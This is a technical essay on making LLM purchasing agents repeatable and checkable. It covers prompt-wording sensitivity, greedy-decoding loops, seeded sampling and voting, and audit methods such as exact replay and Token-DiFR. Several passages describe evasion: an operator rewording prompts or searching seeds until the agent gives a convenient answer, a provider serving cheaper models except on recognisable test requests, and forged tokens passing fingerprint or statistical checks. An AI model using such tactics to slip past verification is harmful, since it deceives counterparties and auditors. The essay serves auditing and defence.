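Measured effects of harmless rewording vary widely. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The instructions described each agent as a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff. Writing this description as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph lowered GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 76 percentage points. The change in format shifted the rate by about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Changing how the agents saw the record of earlier rounds mostly shifted cooperation by less than 10 points.

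Other changes that leave the problem the same can also affect the agent's choice. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplied all the payoffs in a game by a constant. Across ten scales, the cooperation rates of three of the five models varied by more than 15 percentage points. *The Language of Bargaining* (2026) kept the rules and incentives fixed and found that negotiation outcomes differed by language. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) supplied a default answer in two social dilemmas and found that the wording of the line stating the default mattered more than the choice of model.

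In *Read and Ignore* (2026), rewording the prompt affected whether a Qwen model said that it needed an instruction before going further. In one scenario, it said so in six of ten runs with the original prompt, none of ten with one rewording and all ten with another. The difference between none and all is hard to attribute to chance, even with so few runs.

Several studies found much less sensitivity to wording. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) reworded clinical cases for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, sometimes aiming to change every word of the key phrase. The models rarely changed their decisions unless the new wording reversed the ethical meaning. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four models on 262 reworded questions and found no statistically reliable change in their overall choices, although individual changes in opposite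 directions could have cancelled out. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), retelling a public goods game as a community project left the main pattern intact, but the share of free riders among o1-mini agents fell from 69.3% to 45.7%.

How close each decision was may partly explain this. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) put neutral phrases around a set of judgements and counted how often models contradicted themselves. Claude Opus contradicted itself in 33% of borderline cases and 5% of clear ones, and GPT-4o did so in 44% and 7%.

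Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, found a similar pattern in six open-weight models. Their method is closer to greedy decoding than most of the others, because they computed the probability of each possible answer instead of sampling one. They removed apostrophes and accents from French questions or added typing errors. With up to about a tenth of the words altered, accuracy fell by only 0.63 to 1.79 percentage points. The correct answers that turned wrong were mostly those where the top two options had been close in probability. One model could divide 30,000 by 10 twice with a few accents missing from the question, but got it wrong when more were missing.

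As with rounding errors, how strongly the agent prefers "accept" matters more than which decoder it uses. If the decision takes one token, the manufacturer could report the probability of "accept" under a few dozen rewordings. If the agent reasons first, the supplier would have to run the whole exchange with each rewording to see whether any of them changes the agent's choice.

### Rewording until the answer suits

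The manufacturer can also use this sensitivity deliberately, much as a supplier with a copy of the agent can rehearse its opening message. Suppose steel prices fall after the supplier has paid, and the manufacturer wants a counter-offer. It can reword the question to its agent until the answer is "counter", then use that wording for the official reply.

Afterwards, the manufacturer can truthfully say that its agent decoded greedily, and anyone who replays the final exchange will get the same reply. The record of that exchange does not show the discarded attempts. An operator who can freely choose the seed could search through seeds in much the same way, without changing the prompt.

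### Promising less

The manufacturer could stop some of this by fixing the context before the supplier buys steel. It would publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole context, like the one for a sealed seed, and reveal the text after the deal. Changing a single character would change the fingerprint. If the instructions are short or easy to guess, the supplier could discover them early by trying likely texts until one matches. The manufacturer can prevent this by adding a long random string to the context before computing the fingerprint.

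The supplier can't predict a reply from a fingerprint, so it would still need to see the context or trust somebody who has. The fingerprint also doesn't show that the agent ran on that context, which would take a proof of the kind described in a later section. The manufacturer may also have tried a hundred wordings before publishing. Or it may have published several fingerprints so that it could reveal the most convenient one, which both sides could prevent by agreeing on one fingerprint per order.

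Some of the context, such as the supplier's last message or Friday's stock level, doesn't exist yet when the manufacturer publishes the fingerprint. The manufacturer could fingerprint a template that specifies where each later item goes and in what format. This would fix the wording around the stock level but not the number the database returns.

A narrower option is to fix only the last step. The agent could negotiate and reason freely, then fill in a short form with the quoted price, the invoiced price, the quantity and the delivery date. A fresh copy of the model would read only this form and fixed instructions, and answer "accept", "counter" or "refuse" by greedy decoding. Differences in the earlier conversation could then affect the decision only through what the agent writes on the form.

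Whoever fills in the form now has most of the control over the agent's choice. If the agent writes that the valves fail the specification, the last step will predictably output a refusal. The two sides could limit the form to facts that both can check, such as a signed quotation and a carrier's delivery record. With five yes-or-no questions there are only 32 possible forms, so the manufacturer could run the model on all of them and publish the replies, and the supplier wouldn't have to run it.

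A published table of replies is already a simple program. The agent could instead write a rule, like the invoice check described earlier, that both sides could inspect before the supplier buys steel. The wording of the manufacturer's request might affect which program the agent writes, but not the decision once the program is final. An ordinary comparison of two prices also has no near ties that a stray accent or a new date could flip.

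The program still needs reliable facts and something, such as a deposit, to make the manufacturer obey it. If the program's last line is "otherwise, ask the agent", the supplier must again predict what a language model will do in every case the program doesn't cover. The manufacturer could create such a case on purpose, for example by disputing the delivery date.

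## What does deterministic decoding cost in output quality?

Repeatable replies are of little use to the manufacturer if they are bad. Greedy decoding can hurt quality because it changes what the agent tends to write. For example, an agent that reasons at length may repeat itself until it runs out of tokens. A fixed seed doesn't change the odds of a good reply, but if the reply is bad, running the agent again gives the same one.

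### Repetition loops

Language models have repeated themselves under greedy decoding for years. Holtzman and colleagues, who introduced top-p filtering, drew wide attention to the problem in 2019, when GPT-2 was a leading model. It eased as models grew and developers trained them on better instruction-following examples. It came back with reasoning models, which learn from long texts full of rechecking and starting again.

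Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, measured how often this happens. They gave nine open-weight reasoning models the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. Each model answered each problem 20 times at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with room for about 30,000 tokens per answer. The researchers counted an answer as looping if the same string of 30 words or tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. At temperature zero, every model looped on some answers:

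| Model | Answers that looped at temperature zero |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

Within a family, larger models looped less. Both OpenThinker3 models were trained on QwQ-32B's answers, yet the smaller one looped about seven times as often as QwQ-32B. Models looped less at higher temperatures, and the non-reasoning versions of Qwen and Phi-4 looped very little even at temperature zero.

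Most models looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its answers to the hardest problems and 13% to the easiest. The Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on easier problems, because they often found the answer and then repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text" without stopping. A purchasing agent that did this would decide to accept an offer in its reasoning but never tell the supplier.

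These rates come from models with at most 32 billion parameters working on contest mathematics problems, so they are weak evidence of how often a purchasing agent would loop. An agent that replies with one word and no reasoning produces too little text to loop.

### Why a model gets stuck

Pipis and colleagues attribute the loops to errors in what a model learned, and show with a short calculation how such an error can make greedy decoding loop. Suppose that at some point in the training texts, the writer takes the next useful step 70% of the time and goes back to restate the problem 30% of the time. A model that learned these probabilities perfectly would take the useful step under greedy decoding.

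The useful step differs from problem to problem, though, while restating is always done in the same way. If a small model can't tell which of $n$ possible steps is the useful one, training teaches it to spread the 70% evenly over all of them. Restating then becomes its most likely choice whenever

$$0.3 > \frac{0.7}{n}$$

which holds for any $n$ of three or more. With five possible steps, each gets 14%. The greedy decoder restates the problem, arrives back at the same point and restates it again. A decoder that samples at temperature 1 leaves the loop 70% of the time on each visit, although four times out of five it takes a wrong step.

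To test the idea, the researchers trained a small model from scratch to find its way through a diagram with five branches. Under greedy decoding, it kept going back to the start, so it reached the goal in only 5.5% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

They found a second cause in a version of the task where all five branches were equally good first choices. The trained model gave some branches slightly too much probability, and it tended to favour the same ones each time it came back. The greedy decoder therefore kept taking the same wrong branch and reached the goal 44% of the time, compared with about 99% at every temperature above zero that they tried. Loops also reinforce themselves, because a model that has repeated a sentence many times assigns a higher probability to repeating it again.

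Raising the temperature gets a model out of a loop but doesn't teach it what to do instead. In one contest problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept repeating how to put two letters in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the text where the loop began and had the model continue it 50 times at temperature 0.7. According to GPT-5, which they used as a judge, only one continuation contained a useful insight. When QwQ-32B continued from the same place, 34 of its 50 continuations did.

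The manufacturer could also keep greedy decoding and add a repetition penalty, which lowers the logits of tokens that the model has already used. The penalty is a fixed rule, so the output stays deterministic. But it could cause problems for a purchasing agent, which may have to repeat a price or an order number exactly. Better training might remove the need for a penalty. When the researchers changed the training examples in the five-branch task to favour branches not yet tried, the greedy decoder stopped looping and reached the goal every time.

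### The temperatures that developers recommend

Most developers of reasoning models advise users to keep the temperature high enough to avoid loops, according to Pipis and colleagues, who cite the download pages for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) lists recommended temperatures of 0.6 for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, and 1 for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B. If the manufacturer promises greedy decoding with one of these models, it will have to go against the developer's advice.

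Arthur compared greedy decoding with sampling on 160 short puzzles, each asking which of two explanations better fits a story. Greedy decoding more often produced extremely long reasoning, and on some puzzles it led to extended loops. The length of GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning had a standard deviation of 2,801 tokens with greedy decoding and 224 with sampling. Some of that gap probably comes from averaging, since Arthur sampled 25 times per puzzle and used the mean length. For the much larger DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters), the standard deviations were 759 and 613.

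### How much accuracy greedy decoding loses

A loop ruins an answer only if the model would otherwise have got it right. Three studies compared greedy decoding with sampling on the same tasks, and the differences were mostly small.

*EvaLooop* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) had 13 models write a short program, describe it in words, write a new program from the description, and repeat this for up to ten cycles. It counted how many cycles each model completed before its program failed a test, and averaged the results over five runs. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared greedy decoding with three samples at temperature 0.6 on two sets of 60 questions. *A State-Transition Framework for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ran a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with greedy decoding and then 32 times at temperature 0.6.

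| Task | Model | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs (cycles completed) | Average of 13 models | 6.38 | 6.37 |
| Mathematics, 60 questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| Planning puzzles, 60 questions | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 95.0% | 97.2% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 1.5B reasoning model | 78.8% | 80.3% |
| AMC 2023 (contest mathematics) | The same | 62.5% | 63.6% |
| AIME 2024 (harder contest mathematics) | The same | 20.0% | 22.5% |

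Greedy decoding did as well or better in the first two rows. Fang and colleagues suggest that programming has strict rules, so the most probable token is often the best one. Most of the models in their programming test, like Llama 3.1 8B, also don't reason at length before they answer, and the test limited each output to 1,024 tokens. Two of the 13 models, o3-mini and o4-mini, do reason at length, but OpenAI generally doesn't let users set the temperature for such models, so the two settings may have been the same for them.

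The other four rows, where greedy decoding did slightly worse, all come from small reasoning models. The DeepSeek model got nearly all the planning puzzles right with either decoder, and easy problems cause fewer loops in most models. The contest problems were much harder for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues found that repetition caused half of its wrong answers on AIME 2024 under greedy decoding and 26% under sampling.

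Even so, escaping the loops improved the model's accuracy only slightly on the AIME problems. Under greedy decoding, it got 80% of them wrong and ended in repetition on 40% of them. Sampling cut repetition to 20%, but accuracy rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Most of the problems that no longer ended in a loop must have received an ordinary wrong answer instead, as Pipis and colleagues' account would predict. On the easier MATH-500 problems, sampling cut repetition from 6.6% of all problems to 3.7%, and accuracy rose by about half as much as repetition fell.

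These differences are all too small to support firm conclusions. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 2.5 points is less than one problem. In Li and colleagues' test, greedy decoding gained four questions out of 60 with Llama and lost one or two with the DeepSeek model. Those two results come from different models and different tasks, so the test can't show whether the model or the task mattered.

None of these studies tested whether a model would honour a quoted price. If the manufacturer's agent answers directly, greedy decoding will probably reduce the quality of its answers only slightly. If the agent uses a small reasoning model to work through disputed contracts, the manufacturer should expect some loops and measure how often they occur on its own orders before it promises anything. It also has to agree with the supplier on what happens when no reply arrives. Under the smart contract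 described earlier, which pays the supplier if no "accept" comes by the deadline, the manufacturer would lose its deposit each time the agent looped.

### What a fixed seed costs

The manufacturer can avoid most of this by running its agent at the recommended temperature with a fixed seed. The noise that gets a model out of a loop can be the same on every run, so the agent can explore as freely as any sampled agent and still write the same text each time. However, rounding errors change its output more easily than they change a greedy agent's.

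On average, a fixed seed costs nothing in quality. Let $A(x, s)$ be 1 if the agent gives a good reply to prompt $x$ with seed $s$, and 0 if it doesn't. If the manufacturer draws one seed at random and uses it for $m$ prompts, the expected share of good replies is

$$\mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} A(x_i, s)\right] = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{E}_s\left[A(x_i, s)\right]$$

The right-hand side is the share under ordinary sampling with a new seed for every prompt. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time with new seeds therefore has an expected success rate of 90% with a fixed seed.

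This holds only if the manufacturer draws the seed without looking at the outputs. Suppose it tries 100 seeds on 100 test orders and keeps the best. Even if every seed has a true success rate of 90%, the best seed will typically succeed on 96 or 97 of the test orders, but on only about 90% of new orders.

The formula also describes an average over possible seeds, but the manufacturer has only one. The seed's effects should roughly average out if the orders are all different, but if they are nearly identical, the agent applies the same noise to nearly the same logits every time. With the logits from the first section, every order would get "counter" under seed A and "accept" under seed B, while fresh seeds would give "accept" on 55% of orders. The manufacturer can prevent this by publishing a rule that computes a separate seed for each order, for example from a fixed number and the order number.

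### Failures that repeat

Software often deals with an occasional failure by trying again. Take an agent with a 90% chance of giving a usable reply, and suppose that every failure is bad luck that a new draw could reverse. Out of 1,000 orders, the number still without a usable reply would be:

| After attempt | Fresh seed for each attempt | Same seed for each attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
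| 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | 1 | 100 |

Greedy decoding has the same problem as the fixed seed. The two columns start out equal, so a manufacturer that measured only first attempts would see no difference.

The table shows the worst case for a fixed seed. At the other extreme, the agent always succeeds on 90% of orders and never on the rest, so retrying with a fresh seed doesn't help either. Real agents seem to fall in between, based on Li and colleagues' results. Llama gave the same answer in all three samples on 75% of the mathematics questions, and the DeepSeek model did so on 93% of the planning puzzles. A retry with a fresh seed could change the outcome mainly on the remaining 25% of questions and 7% of puzzles.

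The manufacturer could keep the benefit of retries by publishing a numbered list of seeds. The agent uses the first seed, moves to the second if the reply fails a stated test, and so on. Anyone with the list and the other inputs can still work out the final reply, and at a 90% success rate the agent needs 1.11 runs per order on average. The test has to be mechanical, such as whether the reply is one of the three permitted words and arrived within the token limit. If the manufacturer could reject any reply it considered poor, it could skip an inconvenient "accept" and keep trying seeds until one gave "counter".

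### Voting over a published list of seeds

A mechanical test can't catch a reply that has the right form but is wrong. To reduce such errors, operators often run a model several times. In majority voting, the operator uses the most common answer. Arthur did this with 25 runs for two of the models and ten for DeepSeek-R1. In best-of-$n$ selection, a separate program or model scores $n$ answers, and the operator uses the one with the highest score.

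Voting and scoring both need answers that differ. Five greedy runs, or five runs with the same seed, all give the same answer, so the vote is always unanimous and the scorer has nothing to choose between. The gain from varied answers depends on how often a single run is right. The figures below assume five independent runs, a question with only one possible wrong answer, and a scorer that makes no mistakes.

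| Single run is right | Majority vote of five is right | Best of five is right |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 92% |
| 60% | 68% | 99% |
| 90% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Voting favours the agent's most frequent answer, so it makes an agent worse if it usually makes the same mistake. Best-of-$n$ can still pick out one of that agent's rarer good answers, but it needs a scorer that can distinguish good answers from bad ones. Programmers can score code by running tests, but few scorers could be used to judge whether a firm should accept a delivery of valves.

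The manufacturer doesn't have to give up determinism to vote. It can publish a list of $n$ different seeds, run the agent once with each, and use the most common reply:

$$\text{output} = \text{vote}\big(F(\dots, s_1),\ F(\dots, s_2),\ \dots,\ F(\dots, s_n)\big)$$

Here $F$ is the function from the first section, with the weights, context and decoder held fixed. Every term has only one value, so the vote has only one result, provided the manufacturer also publishes a rule for ties. With best-of-$n$, the manufacturer has to publish the scorer and fix its decoding.

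Voting can also correct a weakness of greedy decoding, because it counts final decisions instead of following the most likely first word. One agent in the trust game honoured 67% of its deals when sampled and none under greedy decoding. If the manufacturer drew 25 seeds at random for that agent, there would be about a 96% chance that most of them led to honouring the deal. Once the manufacturer had published the list, the supplier could run all 25 and know the result for certain.

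A clear majority also protects the reply from small rounding errors. If 20 of 25 runs end in "accept", changing one or two of them doesn't change the reply. A supplier rehearsing different openings could still find one that persuades the model, but would have trouble finding one that works by luck. If each run has an independent 5% chance of conceding a higher price, the chance that at least 13 of 25 concede is far below one in a billion.

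Making $n$ runs takes $n$ times the computation of one. The runs can go in parallel, so the manufacturer need not take 25 times as long to reply if it has enough hardware. At the 5 cents a run assumed earlier, 25 runs cost $1.25, which is trivial for a $50,000 order but might not be for a box of screws. The supplier pays another $1.25 for every rehearsal.

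## Can a counterpart that holds the weights check the decoding?

A published list of seeds reassures the supplier only if the agent uses it. Suppose the supplier ran its copy with the published seed, got "accept" and bought the steel, but the real agent then replied "counter". The manufacturer insists that its agent followed the announced procedure. If the model has open weights and the manufacturer hands over the full context, the supplier can test that claim by replaying the recorded exchange through the model and checking whether the announced decoder gives the recorded tokens. The manufacturer can use the same test on a provider it pays to run the model.

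### Exact replay

The simplest check is to run the exchange again with the same weights, context, decoder, seed, software and type of chip, and compare the two outputs byte for byte. If honest runs always match, a single different byte shows that something changed.

Eigen Labs, a blockchain company, sells a service that works this way. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper by its engineers, describes the design. The customer signs a request that fixes the model, the software package, the GPU type, the driver version, the decoder and the seed. The provider runs the model, signs a receipt containing fingerprints of the request and the output, and publishes the receipt with encrypted copies of both. For a set period, anyone can challenge the result. If someone does, a committee reruns the request, and each member votes on whether the new output matches the original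 byte for byte. If fewer than two thirds vote that it does, the provider loses a deposit.

Whether the deposit deters cheating depends on how often somebody challenges. If cheating gains the provider $G$, the deposit is $S$ and the chance of a challenge is $\pi$, then cheating brings an average of

$$(1-\pi)G - \pi S$$

which is negative when $\pi$ exceeds $G/(G+S)$. With $1,000 to gain and a deposit of $19,000, a challenge to more than one result in 20 is enough.

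To test the service, the engineers ran a set of 1,000 prompts on two separate machines with Nvidia H100 chips and took a fingerprint of the prompt, logits and tokens each time. All the fingerprints matched across 10,000 runs, and they still matched when the engineers changed the batch size by up to 20% or gave the GPUs other work at the same time. None matched between an H100 and an older A100. The logits differed by only about one part in ten million, but a difference that small changes the fingerprint even if every token is the same, so the 0% match rate doesn't show how often the two chips wrote different text.

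EigenCloud's *Deterministic Inference Is Here*, a company blog post, describes the mismatch between chips as "physics" that engineers can't get around, but the technical paper lists a fix as future work. The paper reports that determinism adds 1.8% to the time per reply.

All these figures come from the company that sells the service. *CoRun* (2026), which describes a different method for making output repeatable, provides some separate evidence that exact replay works for sampled text. It ran 32 prompts at temperature 0.6 with a fixed seed, first one at a time and then in a batch of 32. All three models tested produced identical tokens with identical probabilities both times. Each output was at most eight tokens long, enough for the purchasing agent's one-word reply but far too short for its reasoning.

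An honest provider can still fail an exact replay check. During testing, Eigen Labs' engineers traced some mismatches to faulty memory and fixed them by turning on error correction. A provider that left error correction off could lose its deposit because of a bad memory chip.

The receipts also don't yet record the agent's calls to outside tools, although the company plans to add signed logs of them. Until it does, a manufacturer could blame an awkward reply on what the stock database returned. A match shows only that the provider ran the request it received, so the supplier still has to compare that request with the context it rehearsed on, because the manufacturer may have signed a different one.

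### Replaying part of the text

A full replay takes as long as writing the original reply. *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2025) suggests regenerating only some of the text. The checker gives the model the prompt and the first part of the recorded text, has it continue, and compares the continuation with the record. Llama 3 took 32.13 seconds to write a 792-token answer and 2.59 seconds to regenerate the last 50 tokens. Regenerating the last 400 took 19.85 seconds, so the saving shrinks as the checker covers more of the text. The method also needs identical hardware and software. If the agent samples, the checker has to restore the random-number generator to its state at the token where regeneration begins.

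To catch changes elsewhere in the text, several checkers can each pick segments at random. If a text has $k$ segments, of which $f$ are altered, and each of $q$ checkers tests $r$ of them, the chance that at least one checker finds a change is

$$1 - \left(\frac{\binom{k-f}{r}}{\binom{k}{r}}\right)^{q}$$

If two of 20 segments are altered, a checker that tests one segment finds a change 10% of the time, and at least one of ten such checkers finds a change 65% of the time.

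If the supplier checks only the last segment, which contains the reply, it can miss an earlier edit. The manufacturer could have replaced "So" with "However" early in the agent's reasoning and let the model write the rest. The model would then have produced "counter", and the last segment would pass the check.

The supplier can check the finished text without sampling, by running the model over it in a single parallel pass, as LLM-42 does in its checks. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates that such a check takes about 1% as much computation as generation. The paper's timings suggest slightly more, about 2.6%, with 33 milliseconds for the check and 1,278 for generation. Either figure is low enough for the supplier to check every token.

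VeriLLM is a system for networks in which strangers' computers each run part of a model. It uses a verifiable random function, which produces numbers that nobody can predict but anyone can confirm afterwards. These numbers determine which computers do the checking and which of the model's internal numbers they have to reveal, so that a checker can't approve everything without doing the work. The random function isn't used to choose tokens. When VeriLLM checks a token, it tests whether that token had the highest logit. This test works for greedy decoding, but an honestly sampled token would often fail it.

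Wang and colleagues also allow for rounding. They ran the same model on an Apple M4 and an Nvidia RTX 5090 and compared 3,584 internal values. Of these, 1,240 matched exactly and nearly all the rest were close. When the Nvidia machine ran a compressed version of the model instead, only 29 matched exactly. A checker can therefore recognise the right model on a different chip even when many of the values differ slightly.

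### The gap between the claimed token and the expected one

Karvonen and colleagues apply the same idea to sampled tokens. Their method, Token-DiFR (short for "divergence from reference"), measures how far each recorded token is from the one that the checker would have chosen with the same seed. It has four steps:

1. The checker feeds the prompt and the whole recorded text through a trusted copy of the model.
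2. At each position, it draws the noise that the seed prescribes and adds it to the logits.
3. It finds the token with the highest total.
4. It subtracts the total for the recorded token from that highest total.

If $\ell_v$ is the checker's logit for token $v$, $g_v$ is the seeded noise and $T$ is the temperature, the gap for a recorded token $t$ is

$$\delta = \max_v\,(\ell_v + T g_v) - (\ell_t + T g_t)$$

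The formula multiplies the noise by the temperature instead of dividing the logits by it. This doesn't change which token is selected, and it keeps the gap in units of logits, so the checker can compare gaps across temperatures.

In the opening example, seed A gave "counter" the highest total. If the provider claims that the agent said "accept" under seed A, the gap is 0.4:

| Reply that the provider claims | Total under seed A | Gap |
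|---|---|---|
| accept | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| counter | 2.7 | 0 |
| refuse | 0.1 | 2.6 |

The supplier is at greater risk under seed B, where the correct reply is "accept" but the manufacturer may want to send "counter". The totals are 2.9 and 1.6, so a false "counter" leaves a gap of 1.3.

The checker takes the recorded text as input and tests each position separately, because two separately generated texts mostly keep disagreeing after their first mismatch, as Gond and colleagues observed. *IMMACULATE* (2026), another auditing method, compares a provider's run with an idealised run without rounding errors, and it also has to align the two runs first.

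If the checker's top-p filter would have removed the recorded token, the gap is infinite. Karvonen and colleagues cap such values so that a few extreme tokens don't dominate the average. Choosing the cap well could cut the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five.

Rounding produces some gaps even in honestly generated text, so the checker first has to measure how large they normally are. It runs the announced set-up on hardware it trusts, perhaps on several types of chip, and averages the gaps over batches of tokens. It then sets a threshold that few honestly generated batches exceed and treats any batch above it as suspect.

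This version of the test is for Gumbel-max sampling. For software that uses the dart method instead, the researchers have a version that measures how near the dart landed to the recorded token's piece of the line. They have only outlined a version for speculative decoding, a common way to save time in which a small model proposes tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. That version would require the provider to record which tokens the large model accepted. A supplier that wants to check the agent's replies should therefore ask the manufacturer to name its sampling software and turn off any shortcuts the test can't handle.

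### How many tokens the test needs

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. In each of nine main configurations, every model answered 2,000 prompts with up to 512 tokens per reply. Some configurations were honest but used different chips, numbers of GPUs or software. Others contained a deliberate fault: a wrong seed, weights compressed to 4 bits, an 8-bit memory of earlier tokens, or a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

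According to the paper, over 98% of tokens match when the provider is honest, but the appendix shows that for Qwen3-30B, 97% match on a different chip and 95% match with different software.

A high match rate can mislead, though. With the wrong seed, between 76% and 85% of tokens still matched, because at most points in a text one token is much more likely than any other. A supplier that finds 80% agreement might think the provider used the right seed on a noisy machine when the provider actually used the wrong seed.

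The table gives results for Qwen3-30B, the hardest of the three models. Each figure is the chance that a faulty batch scores higher than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Fault | 1 token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.57 | 0.9999 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8-bit memory | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
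| Temperature 1.1 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The test detected a wrong seed or 4-bit weights within a few hundred tokens. The small change in temperature was much harder to detect. For the two smaller models, a few thousand tokens were enough, even on mixed hardware. For Qwen3-30B, the same was true when the checker and the provider had the same set-up, but the test missed the change when the honest samples came from a mixture of chips, because the extra noise hid it.

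The test can also catch faults that the provider doesn't know about. The researchers mention a bug at Anthropic that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and went unnoticed for weeks. They simulated a similar bug by making the sampler ignore the logits for 1% of tokens and pick one of the top two at random. With Qwen3-30B on mixed hardware, the plain average didn't reveal the bug, but a score counting only the rarest, largest gaps revealed it within 10,000 tokens.

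### Checking greedy output without a seed

At temperature zero, the noise drops out of the formula, and the gap is the top logit minus the logit of the recorded token. The checker doesn't need a seed or need to know how the provider draws random numbers, so anyone can test a provider of an open-weight model by sending it greedy requests.

Karvonen and colleagues did this in November 2025 with five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B, collecting about half a million tokens from each. Groq's output was close to that of the full 16-bit model, and Silicon Flow's resembled an 8-bit version, as each company advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra had larger gaps. But Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt format with an older hidden system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. The test couldn't distinguish this change in context from a fault in the decoding. A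 supplier that finds large gaps should compare the two contexts before accusing anyone.

A dishonest provider could pass such tests by running the full model for every request at temperature zero and a cheaper one for all the others. Few customers use temperature zero for ordinary work, so the provider could tell from the setting which requests were likely to be tests.

If the manufacturer has promised greedy decoding, its real orders also run at temperature zero, so the provider can't use the setting to tell tests from orders. The provider might still recognise a test by its content or by the account that sent it. VeriLLM addresses this by sending checks and real work through the same channel in the same format.

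The supplier can avoid the problem by checking the record of its own order instead of sending test requests. Behaving well on a thousand tests doesn't help a provider if someone later examines the one reply it falsified. To check a sampled reply, the supplier needs the seed.

### Why fingerprints and statistics are not enough

Some checks compare the model's internal numbers, called activations, instead of its tokens. In TOPLOC, the provider records the 128 largest activations in the model's final layer at intervals, and a checker recomputes them from the finished text. Activation-DiFR, by Karvonen and colleagues, compresses the activations with a random projection, which mixes the numbers together while roughly preserving the distances between activations. It detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly from two tokens, while Token-DiFR needed about 300. It was as accurate as TOPLOC while sending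 25% to 75% less data.

Matching activations prove that the right model processed the text, but not how the tokens were chosen. Suppose a manager at the manufacturer replaces the model's "accept" with "counter". The manufacturer then runs the correct model over the edited text and records its activations. The supplier recomputes them from the same text and gets a perfect match, even though the model never chose "counter".

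These fingerprints are useful against a provider that wants to save money by using a cheaper model, because making them requires running the expensive model anyway. But a manufacturer that wants to get out of an order doesn't mind paying for one more run, so the supplier needs a test of the tokens themselves.

Another group of tests checks whether a provider's outputs have the right statistics. Karvonen and colleagues describe one, the Rank-based Uniformity Test, which compares each reply from the provider with about 100 replies from a trusted copy. Such tests don't need the seed, and some work even if the provider reveals only its text. They accept any output the model might plausibly have produced.

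A test that checks only the overall proportions of replies has a serious weakness for the supplier. At temperature 1, the purchasing agent should accept 55% of orders, counter 33% and refuse 12%. The manufacturer could ignore the agent and pick the replies itself, countering when steel prices have fallen and accepting when they have risen. It would still pass the test as long as it kept to these proportions overall. With a fixed seed, every order has one correct reply, so the manufacturer can't rearrange the replies.

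A similar trick worked against a test that measures how likely the recorded tokens were on average. A provider running a 4-bit model could lower the temperature, for example to 0.89 for Qwen3-8B, so that this average matched the full model's. The test then did little better than chance, but Token-DiFR still detected the 4-bit model.

### One decision among thousands of tokens

Token-DiFR tests batches, which suits a customer who suspects a provider of using cheaper weights, because that fault affects thousands of replies. But a broken commitment may affect only one reply. If the manufacturer follows the procedure on every order except the largest, and sends a false "counter" with a gap of 1.3, that token raises the average gap of a 10,000-token batch by 0.00013, which is too little for any threshold on the average to detect.

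The supplier should therefore look at the gap at the decisive token. A gap of 0.4 is stronger evidence of dishonest decoding if honest decoding rarely produces one that large. In the tests with Llama on matching H200 chips, fewer than one in 1,000 honestly decoded tokens had a finite gap above 0.12. When Qwen3-30B ran on an A100 and was checked on an H200, about one in 100 had a gap above 0.6.

Suppose the manufacturer falsifies 1% of its replies and each false reply leaves a gap of at least 0.4. Out of 10,000 replies, 100 would be false. At Llama's rate, fewer than ten of the 9,900 honest replies would show a gap that large, so over 90% of the replies with such gaps would be false. At the rate for Qwen3-30B on different chips, about 100 honest replies would show one, so about half of the accusations based on such gaps would be wrong.

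Even these estimates are too favourable to the supplier, because they use rates for ordinary text, where most tokens have no close alternative and so almost never produce a gap. Honest gaps must be more common at a token like the agent's reply, where three words are plausible. Before relying on the test, the supplier should measure honest gaps on a few thousand invented orders, using the same model and the same pair of chips.

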